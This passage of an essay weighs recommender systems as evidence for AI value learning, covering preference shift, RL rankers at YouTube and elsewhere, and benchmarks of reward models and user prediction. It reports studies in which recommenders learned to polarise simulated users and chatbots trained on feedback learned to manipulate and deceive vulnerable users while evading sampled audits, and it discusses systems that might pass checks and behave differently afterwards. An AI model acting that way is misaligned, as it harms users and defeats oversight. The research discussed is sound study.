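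The evidence for thick models is also thin so far. In their own comparison of the approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe them as "still mostly theoretical", and people can agree that a procedure was fair even if it didn't capture what they would endorse in an unfamiliar case. Researchers could test whether it does by adapting the design of the books-and-films tests. They could interview people about some kinds of large decisions, leave out another kind entirely, and see whether the recorded values or a model trained on the same people's choices came closer to what they decided in the omitted kind after careful thought.

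## What changes when the system plans ahead

The third difference doubters point to is that recommenders mostly pick the next item, whereas an advanced AI might choose each action for its effects months later. This difference matters most for the lesson about preference shift. A system that ignores future rewards can change people's preferences by accident, but one that counts future rewards can score higher by changing those preferences.

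### One choice over three evenings

A myopic recommender chooses the items with the best predicted immediate response, while one that plans chooses actions for their predicted effects over many later steps. Suppose a feed can show a user either content A or content B for three evenings. A produces 1 unit of engagement each evening. B produces only 0.6 on the first evening, but it changes the user's taste, so it produces 1.3 on each of the next two.

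| | Evening 1 | Evening 2 | Evening 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Content B | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

The myopic system compares 1 with 0.6 and picks A. The planner compares 3.0 with 3.2 and picks B.

Engineers usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. B's total is then 0.6 + 1.3*γ* + 1.3*γ*², which exceeds A's only if *γ* is above about 0.76. With *γ* at 0.5, the system takes the future into account but still picks A, because A's total is 1.75 and B's is about 1.58. A system that plans only a little may therefore behave the same as one that doesn't plan.

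The same engagement numbers could result from different effects on the user. B might be a slow drama that she came to love, or political videos that left her angrier and keen for more. Or her taste may never have changed, and B just introduced her to a channel full of videos she would always have liked.

### Which taste should count

If B did change her taste, someone has to decide whether to judge the result by her old taste or her new one. Suppose that with her new taste she would value A at 0.8 an evening.

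| Taste used as the standard | A for three evenings | B for three evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Her original taste | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Whatever taste she has that evening | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| The taste B leaves her with | 2.4 | 3.9 |

A planner that adds up engagement uses the standard in the middle row by default, even if nobody chose it. The standard in the top row protects her from manipulation, but it would also count against a teacher who got her to enjoy opera. Under the standard in the bottom row, almost any lasting change is acceptable.

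In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues modify the usual mathematical model of a planning system, which has one fixed reward function, so that the reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. They show that methods which wrongly assume fixed preferences can reward an AI for influencing people in ways those people may not want. They also compare eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

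Developers could use Russell's idea of meta-preferences and ask the user which changes to her preferences she would welcome, but the AI might influence that answer too. Developers would probably have to ask before the system had much contact with her, when she knows least about the changes.

### How YouTube's recommender learned to look ahead

Some recommenders now plan ahead, though in 2019 most did not. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, wrote that practical systems were largely myopic, and then tested an alternative on YouTube's home page. The existing ranker scored a video partly by how much immediate engagement it was expected to bring. Their version replaced that figure with an estimate of engagement over the current visit and later ones, within a set number of days.

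The model did this without simulating anyone's future. After each click, it learned to predict

engagement now + discounted expected value of the next visit

and it took the second term from its own earlier estimates. Say someone watches a video for 10 minutes. On her next visit she sees two videos, with a 70 per cent chance of picking the first and a 30 per cent chance of picking the second, and the model values them at 20 and 40 minutes in the long run. The next visit is worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26 minutes. With a discount of 0.9, the figure for the first video is 10 + 23.4 = 33.4. When the model repeats this over a huge number of visits, the value of what people do later gradually passes back to the videos that came before.

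In a three-week live test, users who got recommendations from the planning system had longer sessions than users of the myopic system. Ie and colleagues also ran a simulation, in which they assumed that good documents keep users around for longer. The planning versions therefore recommended documents of much higher quality than the myopic one. This suggests that planning can help the user, at least where quality keeps people coming back.

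*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a second YouTube system, which added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. The largest reported gain, 0.85 per cent more viewing time, was between two versions that both used reinforcement learning, so it isn't evidence that planning ahead beats myopic ranking.

YouTube later gave this kind of learning a bigger role. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, report launching a system that takes the usual short-term predictions and learns to combine them for long-term satisfaction, where a formula like X's would use fixed weights. It orders videos by

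chance of a click ÷ (chance of a click + chance of leaving the page) × lift

where the chances apply when the user looks at that video, and lift is how much more future reward YouTube expects if she clicks on it than if she leaves the page. Suppose video X has a 10 per cent chance of a click, a 10 per cent chance of making her leave and a lift of 4, while Y has chances of 6 and 2 per cent and a lift of 3. X scores 0.5 × 4 = 2 and Y scores 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. Y goes first although she is less likely to click on it.

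The first version improved YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 per cent over the hand-designed formula (error range 0.04 to 0.38). Better modelling of how people scan a page added another 0.66 per cent. YouTube put the system on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts.

### What other platforms have tried since

According to Wu and colleagues, most deployed systems in 2024, including those at Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, still used a hand-designed formula to combine predictions. Engineers often tuned the formula's weights automatically, sometimes with reinforcement learning. More recent work targets longer-term outcomes, but much of it does not involve planning.

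*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes how Pinterest predicts whether people will return to an image they saved, on the same day or within a week. In a two-month test in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent. Predicting a return looks further ahead than predicting a click, but it still concerns one delayed response to one item, and a system can do it without considering what to show next.

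Netflix's researchers state a similar goal. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker built on a large language model and says it should maximise "expected long-term member utility", which the researchers treat as a proxy for satisfaction and retention. The ranker beat Netflix's existing one in a large live test. Its training gives more weight to examples of high-value engagement, such as long viewing or a thumbs-up. This weighting identifies which past choices were good, but it does not involve predicting how a recommendation will change a member's later choices.

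Other platforms do use reinforcement learning. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) applies it to the relationship between a viewer and a particular creator. In a test on a fifth of the users of Kuaishou's short-video feed, average watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent, which the researchers call highly significant for a platform of that size. An earlier test of the same method, on the live streams of the Kwai app, aimed to increase the platform's revenue, so a system that plans far ahead can serve the company's interests instead of the user's.

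The largest gains come from *RecoMind* (2025), which compared a reinforcement learning system with a greedy one-step system in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. With the reinforcement learning system, people watched 8.85 per cent more videos, and watches of at least 10 seconds rose by 15.81 per cent. The system planned only within a single session.

Some large recommenders choose items for their later effects, but their teams usually report horizons of hours, days or weeks. An AI that plans over years differs from these recommenders in how far ahead it plans, and Khosrowi's examples from schools suggest that differences in amount are easier to correct for than a causal path that doesn't exist in the new setting.

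### Novel plans or repeated successes

*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, by Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, proposed work on recommenders as a way to make progress on aligning advanced AI. Rohin Shah objected that the core of the alignment problem is an AI that acts deliberately and plans in situations it hasn't met before, and that recommenders don't do this. Vendrov replied that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning and were "definitely capable of generating and executing complex novel sequences of actions" towards an objective. He added that they faced new situations all the time, unlike systems in the toy environments common in alignment research.

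Shah asked how he knew. In most cases Shah was aware of, it seemed better to think of such systems as "repeating things that worked well in the past". He said some of the very largest projects might be exceptions, such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, and the systems that played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

The engineering papers mostly support Shah's account of the mechanism. YouTube's learned ranking function has only around 10,000 parameters. It learns from the past few days of viewing and sorts one page at a time, without searching through possible sequences of pages.

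The data also make long, original plans hard to learn. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself, but a recommender can't practise on a copy of the public. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), as at YouTube, the system learns from records of what earlier systems showed people. Engineers correct for the mismatch by giving each record the weight

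chance that the new system would make this choice ÷ chance that the old system made it

If the new system would show a video 3 per cent of the time and the old one showed it 1 per cent of the time, each record of that choice gets a weight of three in training. For a sequence of four such choices, the weights multiply to 81, so a few lucky sessions could dominate the training. Chen and colleagues therefore ignored the weights of later choices and capped each remaining weight at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52 per cent. A sequence that no earlier system showed has no record to weight, although the model can still estimate its value from similar items.

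Vendrov is right that new videos arrive constantly, so a recommender can't keep making exactly the same suggestions. When Chen and colleagues introduced their correction, the share of suggestions from outside the old system's favourites nearly tripled. But choosing different videos falls well short of finding a new strategy.

But who is right may not matter much for preference shift. If people watched a lot after being shown B in the past, a system that only repeats what worked will show B again, even if it doesn't represent that B changed anyone.

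### Simulations of systems that change their users

Russell makes the strongest claim of this sort in *Human Compatible*. He argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks will learn to make people more predictable, since it can then show them items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and that the algorithm therefore pushes people towards extremes.

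Even if this would happen with a powerful enough system, it may not be happening now. Changing a person's politics is slow and difficult, and the resulting gain in clicks may be tiny compared with the gain from showing her things she already likes. The gain could easily be too small to distinguish from random variation in clicks.

Simulations suggest the incentive is real. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender of political content that used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action from experience. The system consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations. It could then reliably please them with content that matched their polarised views. This is the three-evening example with politics in place of B, and Q-learning is the simple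 kind of algorithm Shah had in mind.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike asked whether a system could acquire this incentive even if its designers tried to keep it myopic. They added an outer layer of training that adjusts how the system learns and keeps the adjustments that perform best over time. The system could then start to improve its score by changing its users, even though the inner learner still had a short-term objective. Their evidence comes from small artificial tests and a toy model of content recommendation.

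Real platforms have an outer layer of this kind, because engineers test competing versions of a ranker and keep the winner. If they judge the versions by retention, they could gradually select for a ranker that changes users, even though no version plans ahead. The tests often last only a week or two, which limits how much they could favor rankers that change users slowly.

Carroll and colleagues had earlier proposed a way to look for such effects before launch. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, from 2022, has three parts:

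1. Train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender.
2. Compare that with a set of "safe shifts", such as the way preferences would develop if the system didn't interfere.
3. Penalise the new recommender for moving people outside that set.

In simulation, the method estimated preferences and their changes well, and the penalised recommender avoided manipulation while still getting engagement. The researchers could check the estimates because they had created the users and knew their preferences. With real people, they would have to infer preferences from behaviour, which is ambiguous. The standard of "no interference" is also debatable, because some people drift into bad habits on their own and some are glad that a system introduced them to something new.

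### Evidence from real users

None of these simulations shows that a deployed recommender has changed what anybody wants. Field studies support more modest claims. People who gave up Facebook for four weeks used it less afterwards, so using it had probably sustained a habit. MovieLens moved users' expectations of films towards its own predictions. In the re-ranking experiments on X, the number of hostile posts people saw affected how warmly they felt towards the other party.

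The experiment on X is the best of these because the researchers assigned the feeds at random. It shows that what a feed displays can change people's attitudes, at least for a while. But the attitudes it measured were feelings about a political party, which are not quite the same as preferences for content. Outside researchers chose the rankings, so the experiment can't show that X's own system had learned to exploit the effect.

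Kuaishou's and YouTube's live tests don't settle the matter either, because a rise in later viewing could mean that the system changed people's tastes or that it found better matches for the tastes they already had. A platform could tell these apart by returning both groups to the same ranker after the test and checking whether they still chose differently. If they did, the platform would still need to determine whether people's tastes had changed or they had only learned what was available.

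### When the system knows people's weaknesses

Planning isn't the only way that a capable system could take advantage of people. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a greedy recommender that picks whichever of 1,000 videos a user is most likely to finish that day. Each video has five features that people actually care about, such as genre and story, and five that work on their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user finishes the video is

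*e* raised to the power of −(distance from preferences)² − (distance from irrationalities)²

so a video can succeed by suiting her or by exploiting her. Only the first kind of match benefits her. Her gain is 10 − 100 × (distance from preferences)², where 0 stands for whatever else she would have been doing.

Suppose the squared distances are 0.20 and 0.05 for one video, and 0.05 and 0.60 for another. She has a 78 per cent chance of finishing the first, which leaves her 10 units worse off, and a 52 per cent chance of finishing the second, which leaves her 5 units better off. The greedy system shows her the first video.

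In the simulation, a system with information about both its users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77 per cent of videos, at an average loss to them of 2.4. When a system always picked the video they would most enjoy, they finished only about 46 per cent, with an average gain of about 3. A system that started with only their preferences still left them worse off than if they had done something else. It harmed them less than the other systems built only to get videos finished, but the harm grew as it learned their irrationalities. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know our irrationalities than our values.

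Much of that conclusion follows from the setup, which lets both kinds of feature attract viewers equally but counts only one as good for them. Real features are harder to sort, since plenty of people enjoy a cliffhanger. But the simulation exposes a problem for value learning. Kleinberg and Mullainathan want systems to correct for psychological biases when inferring what people value, which requires a model of those biases. If a system can tell that a man keeps watching because of autoplay, it also has the information needed to keep him watching. Gorman and Armstrong would prefer an AI to learn values directly, but they accept that no system can infer values from behaviour without further assumptions.

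### Chatbots that learn from approval

In the 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested whether the danger extends beyond feeds to chatbots. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in realistic settings, such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings.

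The models reliably learned to get good feedback through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Further safety training and using other language models to filter out bad responses helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

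The experiment used real language models but simulated users, so it doesn't measure how many real people would fall for these tactics or reward them. Its result does fit the GPT-4o episode, in which OpenAI thought user ratings had contributed to flattery. A chatbot also has more ways to influence someone than a feed does, because it can write whatever suits that person instead of choosing from existing posts.

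This is reasonable evidence that the cause behind the fourth lesson extends beyond recommenders. That cause requires a system that is rewarded based on people's responses and can change those responses by means other than serving people better, and these two conditions have little to do with video.

### Whether systems without human-like agency tell us anything

A more radical objection is that no evidence from systems like these bears on the AI that people worry about. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, makes this case against drawing conclusions from language models, and it would apply even more strongly to recommenders. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with the breadth of human ability.)

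Ruthenis says the classic fears concern systems that model the world and choose actions for their consequences, as people do, but with more processing power and different values. The idea comes from observing humans, who can plot, deceive and fight bitterly over small differences in values. Ruthenis accepts the arguments that the language models of 2023 did not secretly plot in this way, and concludes that they belonged to another class of system. Ruthenis compares using them to learn about general intelligence to studying gorilla neurology to learn how to win a debate on moral philosophy.

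On this view, whatever keeps current systems safe also limits what they can do, and laboratories are trying to remove those limits. An engineer might have a sound argument that today's AI is harmless, then unknowingly break one of the argument's assumptions by making a small change to the design.

One critic thought that "nearly no data" was an overstatement, and that careful experiments on current models could reveal a good deal about later ones. The critic also suggested that language models might automate research while doing their serious reasoning in readable text, which would make evidence from current systems more directly applicable. This critic put the chance of something like that at around 15 per cent, and another thought it much higher. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate, but held to the main point that an AGI needn't have the limits of current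 systems.

Another reply is that the analogy with humans needs evidence too. An analogy is only as good as the mechanism the two cases share, and nobody has shown that future AI will share the relevant mechanism with humans. Ruthenis answered that humans are the only generally intelligent systems anyone can observe. That seems a fair reason to take the human case seriously, but not to ignore everything else.

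Steel's method suggests asking which of the four lessons depend on how the system thinks. The lesson that behaviour is a poor guide to values depends on the people being observed. A man who watches crime shows against his better judgement leaves the same misleading record whether a small ranking model or a superhuman planner reads it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes that the observer has perfect knowledge of behaviour, so it still applies to a more intelligent system, though such a system might be better at using other evidence.

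Ruthenis's objection has more force against the lesson about remedies. Where re-ranking, surveys and penalties for preference shift have worked, the systems could not recognise a test or act to defeat it. A system that plotted as people do might pass all of these checks and behave differently afterwards. Evidence from recommenders can show that an incentive to shift users' preferences exists and that simple learning is enough for a system to act on it, but not how far a much better planner would shift them.

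### Learning values and acting on them

Learning what people value is a separate task from acting on it, and planning affects the two differently. The same records are as ambiguous for a planner as for a myopic ranker. Looking further ahead doesn't reveal whether the woman watched B because she loved it or because she couldn't resist it.

Planning can help a system get better records. Ie and colleagues mention that a recommender might give up some engagement now to probe a user's interests. Chen and colleagues found that deliberately varying what YouTube showed to 5 per cent of users, and training on the results, raised viewing time by 0.07 per cent. Robbie's question to Harriet about the hotel is a more thoughtful version of the same idea. But a planner will ask such questions only if better information raises the score it is maximising. If that score is engagement, the system will learn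 more about how to keep Harriet engaged.

Planning clearly changes how much is at stake if the system is wrong about the woman's values. If her original taste is the right standard, the planner loses her 1.2 of the 3 units she could have had by choosing B, a mistake a myopic system would not have made. If she would endorse her new taste on reflection, the planner was right, and the myopic system would have kept her from something good. A longer horizon increases both the possible loss and the possible gain, so a correct account of her values matters more, but planning further ahead does not provide that account.

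Planning ahead also adds an incentive to interfere with the evidence. Suppose a company follows the advice to reward its system for survey ratings instead of clicks. A system that considers only the next item can raise the ratings mainly by picking better items, but one that plans over months could also do so by lowering people's expectations or teaching them to give high marks. The surveys could then become less reliable as the system improved.

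Developers could shorten the horizon, and Carroll and colleagues found in 2024 that the choice of horizon can partly reduce unwanted influence. But a short-sighted system can't carry out the long projects that would make an advanced AI useful. Developers could also break the connection between influencing someone and being rewarded for it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike did this by moving learners between environments, so that none of them benefited from the changes it had caused. A developer might have people who have never used the assistant judge its work, or freeze the model of users' values before the assistant interacts with them. But outside judges know less about what a particular user wants, and a frozen model becomes outdated as she changes her mind for reasons of her own.

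## Whether recommenders are the best large-scale test available

Recommenders differ from an advanced AI in feedback, stakes and planning, so the evidence they provide is imperfect, but it could still be the best anyone has. Vendrov and Nixon made a similar argument in their 2019 essay.

### The case made in 2019

Recommenders have billions of users, and Vendrov and Nixon thought many of them would happily try experimental versions. Recommenders also hold the largest records of real human decisions. A researcher could quickly find out whether a new way of learning from people worked, and try another if it didn't. The essay compared recommenders with simulated robots and gridworlds, in which a simple agent moves around a board of squares. Feedback on a real platform should reflect more of what people care about, including aims that don't arise in gridworlds, such as getting fit or seeing more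 of one's friends.

Recommenders are also under constant attack. Intelligence agencies try to use them to influence elections, and companies try to push their own pages up the rankings. These attackers have far more resources than any team a company could hire to probe its own system. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon wrote that they knew of no better test of robustness than releasing an aligned recommender to the public.

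Vendrov and Nixon used "aligned" to describe a recommender rebuilt to serve what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. Ordinary feeds optimise a proxy, so they were never a test of the systems Vendrov and Nixon wanted to build.

The essay estimates that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10 per cent of the problem of aligning advanced AI. It multiplies this by an estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that doubling the effort on AI risk, then about $10 million a year, would reduce the risk by about 1 per cent. The result is a risk reduction of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. Vendrov had "very low confidence" that the numbers meant anything, and the essay says the true share could be 0.1 per cent or 90 per cent.

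Vendrov and Nixon also warned that success could backfire. If people came to see recommenders as reliable and caring, they might hand more decisions to AI. If the methods behind those recommenders then stopped working in more capable systems, the world could be in more danger than before, despite the technical progress.

### Shah's objection about spillover

Rohin Shah replied that people mainly concerned about advanced AI should do whatever seems best for that problem, which he expected would not be work on recommenders. Both kinds of work need similar skills, so few people would have a special reason to choose recommenders. He also doubted that outsiders would improve on the companies' own efforts unless they had a specific problem to fix.

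Vendrov answered that some changes would be good in most circumstances, such as optimising for people's considered judgement of what they had seen. Shah imagined two ways this could go wrong. The judgements might come from unrepresentative users, so that the system steered everyone away from mindless fun, including people who wanted it. Or people might judge badly, reject all the fun they thought unvirtuous and then stop using the service.

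The essay's own figures support Shah's position. Its guess is that about 100 more people could solve much of the recommender problem within a few years. This might cost roughly $10 million a year, the same as it would have cost to double the effort on AI risk at the time. By these numbers, direct work on AI risk would reduce that risk 10 to 100 times as much as work on recommenders would. However, the comparison leaves out the benefit to the recommenders' users, and the figures are too rough to settle the question.

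But Shah's objection is about where to put new effort. Someone who takes his advice can still learn from what platforms have already done with almost no extra work. How useful that record is depends on how good a test recommenders are.

### What a good test needs

A good test of whether machines can infer what people want would have:

1. enough people and decisions for rare failures to show up
2. a trustworthy measure of what those people really want
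3. a wide range of choices
4. a system that is trying to infer values, beyond predicting behaviour
5. strong optimisation, which exposes flaws in the target
6. data that outsiders can check.

A huge test may teach us very little without a trustworthy measure. Suppose a platform tries a new ranker on 100 million people, and watch time rises by 1 per cent while reported satisfaction falls by 1 per cent. With so many people, both figures are practically certain, but we can't tell from them whether the new ranker better reflects what people want unless someone has already decided which figure counts. Zielnicki and colleagues had excellent data on Netflix viewing but declined to measure welfare, and the Netflix engineer who commented on the 2019 essay did not know how to measure it.

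Different measures of success can also give different results. *HELM* (2026), an evaluation of recommenders built on language models, found a correlation of only 0.31 between a standard accuracy score and its score for human-centred quality. A conventional neural recommender was slightly more accurate than the language models but ranked well below them on quality.

One possible measure is people's own predictions of what they will like. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used a prompt on MovieLens that asked members how they would rate films they had not seen. The prompt appeared 3.0 million times, and members left it unanswered 98.8 per cent of the time. In 551 cases, from 277 members, the person guessed a rating and then rated the film at least a day later.

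| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own guess | 0.69 | 72% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 56% |
| The researchers' matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 64% |
| The researchers' combined model | 0.59 | 66% |

In the joke experiment, a recommender could beat friends and spouses at predicting a person's taste. Here people predicted their own tastes better than the recommenders did, at least as measured by the correlation, but the difference in ordering between people and the two trained models was small enough to be chance. Adding people's own guesses to all the information the recommenders had raised the share of variation explained from 34 to 51 per cent, so people knew something about their tastes that their records did not contain.

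A member might later give a film four stars partly because she had predicted four. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at 238 films that members had rated at least a month before reporting them as unseen. Members' predictions still correlated at 0.67 with those older ratings, which the predictions could not have influenced. On these films, though, the machines predicted ratings as well as people did, or better. The study also covers only films that people went on to rate, and a high rating doesn't show that the evening was well spent.

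The study was possible because MovieLens publishes its data. The large platforms mostly keep theirs private, so the largest datasets are the hardest to check. Even with 3.0 million prompts, the most informative evidence came from only 277 people.

Some researchers hope to fill such gaps by using language models to simulate users. In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026), a model's judgements for 500 users differed from their real ratings by about as much as people's own ratings differ when they rate the same thing twice. However, the model's errors may be biases, which don't average out as a person's inconsistency largely does.

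### A system built to infer goals

Recommenders rarely try to infer why people act, but some research systems do. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer people's goals from their actions without telling it the right answers. The model proposes several goals and gives each a probability. It earns a reward when the goals it rates as most probable are plausible and make the observed actions likely.

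In one task, a person on a grid wants to bring two coloured blocks together. Suppose she carries a red block in the rough direction of both a blue one and a green one. A planning program estimates that her route would have a probability of 0.6 if she wanted blue and 0.2 if she wanted green. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the chance that she wants blue is

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

The model learns to produce such estimates directly, so a helper can start moving before it is certain. It outperformed slower methods that do the full calculation each time, and it helped people in a separate study.

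This system meets the fourth requirement, and the designers can check its answer because they know each simulated person's goal. But the planning program relies on an assumption about how people pursue their goals, the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour alone. That assumption is reasonable for someone carrying a block but doubtful for someone who can't stop watching videos. The tasks, moving blocks around a grid and helping in a simulated household, are also far smaller in scale than those recommenders handle.

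### How well reward models know individuals

Reward models are closer than recommenders to the systems people worry about, because developers use them to train language models. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can identify what a particular person wants. It used 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points that the person asking wanted covered. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one answer that covered the points and another that avoided them. A reward model passed if it ranked the first answer higher.

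The best scores were 72.4 per cent on the arts, 75.9 on lifestyle and 75.5 on society, where guessing would score 50. Models adapted for personal preferences did worse, scoring 49 to 68 per cent.

The 75.9 per cent is hard to interpret because by default the reward models received no information about the person. Ma and colleagues left it out because standard reward models are not trained to use it and do worse when they get it in raw form. The score therefore mostly measures how far one person's wishes overlap with what makes an answer good for anybody. Human reviewers also gave the rejected answers slightly lower marks for general quality, about 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones, so a model could gain some accuracy without considering personal wishes. The top scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, had also written the answers.

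The study does better on optimisation, because Ma and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of several answers and to train another model by reinforcement learning. Scores on their benchmark predicted the quality of the results better than scores on earlier benchmarks did. This makes the study more useful than a test in which the reward model's judgements aren't used to select answers or train a model.

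### Assistants that remember their users

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry memories from one conversation to the next. According to *PersistBench* (2026), these memories usually include the user's preferences and facts about the user, and the software seems to add them at the start of each new conversation. An assistant could therefore learn about someone's job, family and health, a much wider range of information than a film service collects.

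Researchers have mostly tested such memory on easier tasks. According to *Locomo-Plus* (2026), existing benchmarks largely reward recalling what someone said outright, and so neglect goals and preferences that a person only hints at. In PersonaMem, a benchmark of long conversation histories, users revise their preferences over time and the assistant has to act on the latest version. It does this by choosing among four possible responses (*QUMem*, 2026), so guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

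*Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes a harder successor with 1,000 personas and more than 20,000 preferences. The personas never state the preference being tested, so the assistant has to infer it from their choices, reactions and habits. This inference is closer to value learning than recall is. But the benchmark has clear right answers because its designers decide what each persona prefers, which avoids the problem of finding out what a real person wants.

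*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) came closer to studying real people by showing users several responses that used their stored memories in different ways and recording which they preferred. Sometimes a response is better without a stored memory. These preferences are still immediate reactions, though, and *PersistBench* warns that memory could make assistants more sycophantic. After the GPT-4o episode, it would be unwise to treat users' approval as proof that an assistant has understood them.

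### Language models that predict answers

Survey researchers have tried a more direct approach, in which they give a language model information about a person and have it predict that person's answers. In the best-known study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and built an AI agent for each person. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

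Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show why such a figure can mislead. They split each answer into two parts:

answer = average answer to the question + this person's deviation from it

Suppose people rate coriander at 60 out of 100 on average, and Maya gives it 20, a deviation of −40. A model that predicts 60 for everybody will often be close, because most people are near the average, but it uses no information about Maya. In one dataset, predicting the average reached 92.6 per cent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, while the language model reached 89.0 per cent. Ahn and colleagues did not rescore Park's agents in this way, so those agents may have been more accurate than predicting the average.

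The average beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in people's deviations each method explained.

| Method | 18 later studies ("Megastudy") | Survey with repeated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a detailed profile | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Regression that also learned from other people's answers | 9.0% | 15.4% |
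| Most that any method could explain | not measured | 61.2% |

The last row comes from asking the same people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. It shows that people's differences from the average are fairly stable, so inconsistent answers can't be the main reason for the language model's low score. In the Megastudy, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the models that scored between 2.2 and 3.4 per cent, below the older GPT-4.1.

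The model did much better on questions about which policies people supported. It captured 13.4 points of the variation specific to a person and question on ten of these, but only 0.4 on 29 other questions. A profile of someone's background may contain good clues to their politics but almost none to how they will behave in an economic game.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng, who also conducted the MovieLens study, asked about values more directly in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). They gave four language models only people's demographic details and compared the models' predictions with simple statistical baselines. On American social attitudes, no model beat the strongest baseline. On a survey of values in 63 countries, all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline.

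The models also stereotyped people by their politics, which explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. Bigger models did not stereotype less. Training on a vast amount of human writing has not given these models an accurate picture of how values vary between people. However, the models were given only demographics, so the study can't show how well an assistant would do with years of a person's conversations to draw on.

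More personal data helps predict a person's answers, though the improvement doesn't always come from the language model. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), models filled in the rest of a questionnaire from 20, 50 or 80 per cent of a person's answers. They matched people more closely with 50 per cent than with 20. But at reproducing which answers tend to go together, they were mostly not much better than simple baselines based on similarity of meaning.

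A model may also correctly infer what is in someone's mind but fail to use it to predict their behaviour. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with 1,147 two-sentence stories written by language models and checked by human annotators. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. Across the stories, leading models were over 95 per cent accurate on questions about awareness, such as whether Mary knew about the mould. On questions about behaviour, such as whether she would pay or report the mould, the accuracy of several of them, including GPT-5, fell by at least 30 points, while o1-preview scored 84 per cent. Recommenders, by contrast, predict purchases without any account of what the buyer knows. However, the only mental state the stories cover is awareness of a fact, which is simpler than what someone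 values.

### Language models against collaborative filtering

A few studies have compared language models and recommenders on the same people. In *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, Ryu and Yanaka (2025) gave eight language models five of a person's past reviews and asked them to predict the next rating. On films, OpenAI's o3 made smaller errors than matrix factorisation. On books and recipes, all eight did worse than predicting the person's average rating every time, probably because most ratings there were close to the maximum.

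The film comparison was slightly unfair to matrix factorisation, which had only five past ratings per person to learn from, far fewer than commercial recommenders have. It did learn from the ratings of everyone in the test, which was more than the language model saw for any one prediction. The result is good evidence that a language model can make better use of a few written reviews, but weak evidence that it would beat a recommender with a full record.

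*Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 language models with conventional recommenders on fashion, news, video, books and music. Recommenders built on language models predicted clicks up to 5 per cent better on a standard accuracy score and people's next choices up to 170 per cent better on another, but they were too slow for live use. Conventional recommenders that used a language model's representation of each item achieved up to 95 per cent of that performance and ran much faster.

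The language models that did well there had learned from records of people's choices. Liu and colleagues review earlier studies in which language models without such training beat random recommendations but not conventional recommenders. *Do LLMs Understand Collaborative Signals?* (2025) likewise describes language models' ability to reason about patterns across users as limited.

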